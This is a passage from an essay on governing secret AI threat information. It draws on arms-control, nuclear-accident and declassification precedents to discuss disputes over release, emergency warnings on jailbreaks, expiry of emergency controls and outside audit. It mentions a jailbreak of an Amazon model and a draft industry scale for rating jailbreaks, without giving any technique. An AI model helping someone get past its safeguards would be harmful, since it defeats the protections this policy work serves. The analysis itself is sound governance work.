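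The June complaints led to little openness. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures while members of Congress attacked its "ad-hoc" strategy.

The government could at least have published the result of a comparison with weaker models without revealing the technique. For nuclear questions, the best substitute for public criticism may be a second cleared team that has not seen the first team's conclusion.

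### Disputes over release

The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, gave the two countries a forum for disputes over secret information. Under START I, diplomats, military officials and technical experts from both sides met several times a year in a confidential commission. Either country could call a special session, and decisions required consensus. According to Wasil and colleagues, the two sides resolved their disputes under START I. A similar commission under New START failed when Russia stopped attending after October 2021.

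Under consensus, any objector can block the release of a passage, so a combined body might give a small cleared panel a weaker power that no owner could veto. The panel would read the disputed passage. It could not release the passage, but it could announce that an owner had refused and say whether the missing material would change the conclusion. METR already has a similar right in its work with Anthropic.

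In the United States, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel can overrule an agency that refuses to declassify a document, unless the president sides with the agency. States are unlikely to give foreigners that power over their own secrets.

### Emergency warnings

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments agreed on a convention that lists what a state must report about a nuclear accident that could affect its neighbours, including the time, the place and what happened. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary. A combined body could adopt a similar list for attacks, and owners would consent to sharing those items when they joined.

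The members would also have to agree on what counts as an emergency. Anthropic noted that governments had no agreed standard in June for when to act on a jailbreak. It has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first of these. Companies shouldn't grade their own flaws, so the body would need outside testers to apply the scale.

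Waiting for consent could take too long in a fast-moving case. NATO makes many decisions by a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a member objects before a deadline. A combined body could use the same procedure to send out a short warning, with a deadline of, say, two hours. But treating silence as permission to release another country's secrets would be a much bolder step than using it for ordinary business.

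Emergency restrictions should also expire unless someone justifies them. In American federal courts, an emergency order issued without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days. An expiry date would have forced officials to show someone their evidence or let the controls lapse. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a transparent process set by statute.

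### When the secrecy ends

Hersman wants "time-driven downgrading", in which a report moves to a lower classification after a set period. Precedents for the length of that period vary. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Most historically valuable classified American records are declassified after 25 years, with exceptions such as the names of informants.

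The body should decide separately when to release each part of a mixed report, so that nuclear data, which has no release date, does not hold back the rest. An AI training method might need protection for two years and an informant's identity for a lifetime. A fixed date makes little sense for a dangerous biological method, because the method will still work when the date arrives. Experts could instead review it every five years, as the Energy Department does with its classification guides, and release it if a good vaccine or treatment has become widely available.

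### Outside audit

International organisations already let outside auditors check their accounts. An auditor of threat assessments would compare the secret and public versions of a report and say whether the public one was faithful. The Senate Intelligence Committee did this for the American estimate of Iraq's weapons, but only after the invasion.

The auditor should read every public version, not just a sample. If one in twenty were misleading, an auditor who read 20 would have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of finding a misleading one. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would have to read 59, which would take a body that published one assessment a month almost five years to produce.

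The auditor could do this fairly easily in a secure store. With divisions, the auditor would need all the permissions held by the three staffs, which American nuclear law would probably prevent. A hub could show the auditor only questions and answers, so national auditors would have to inspect the evidence behind them, and each would be checking its own government.
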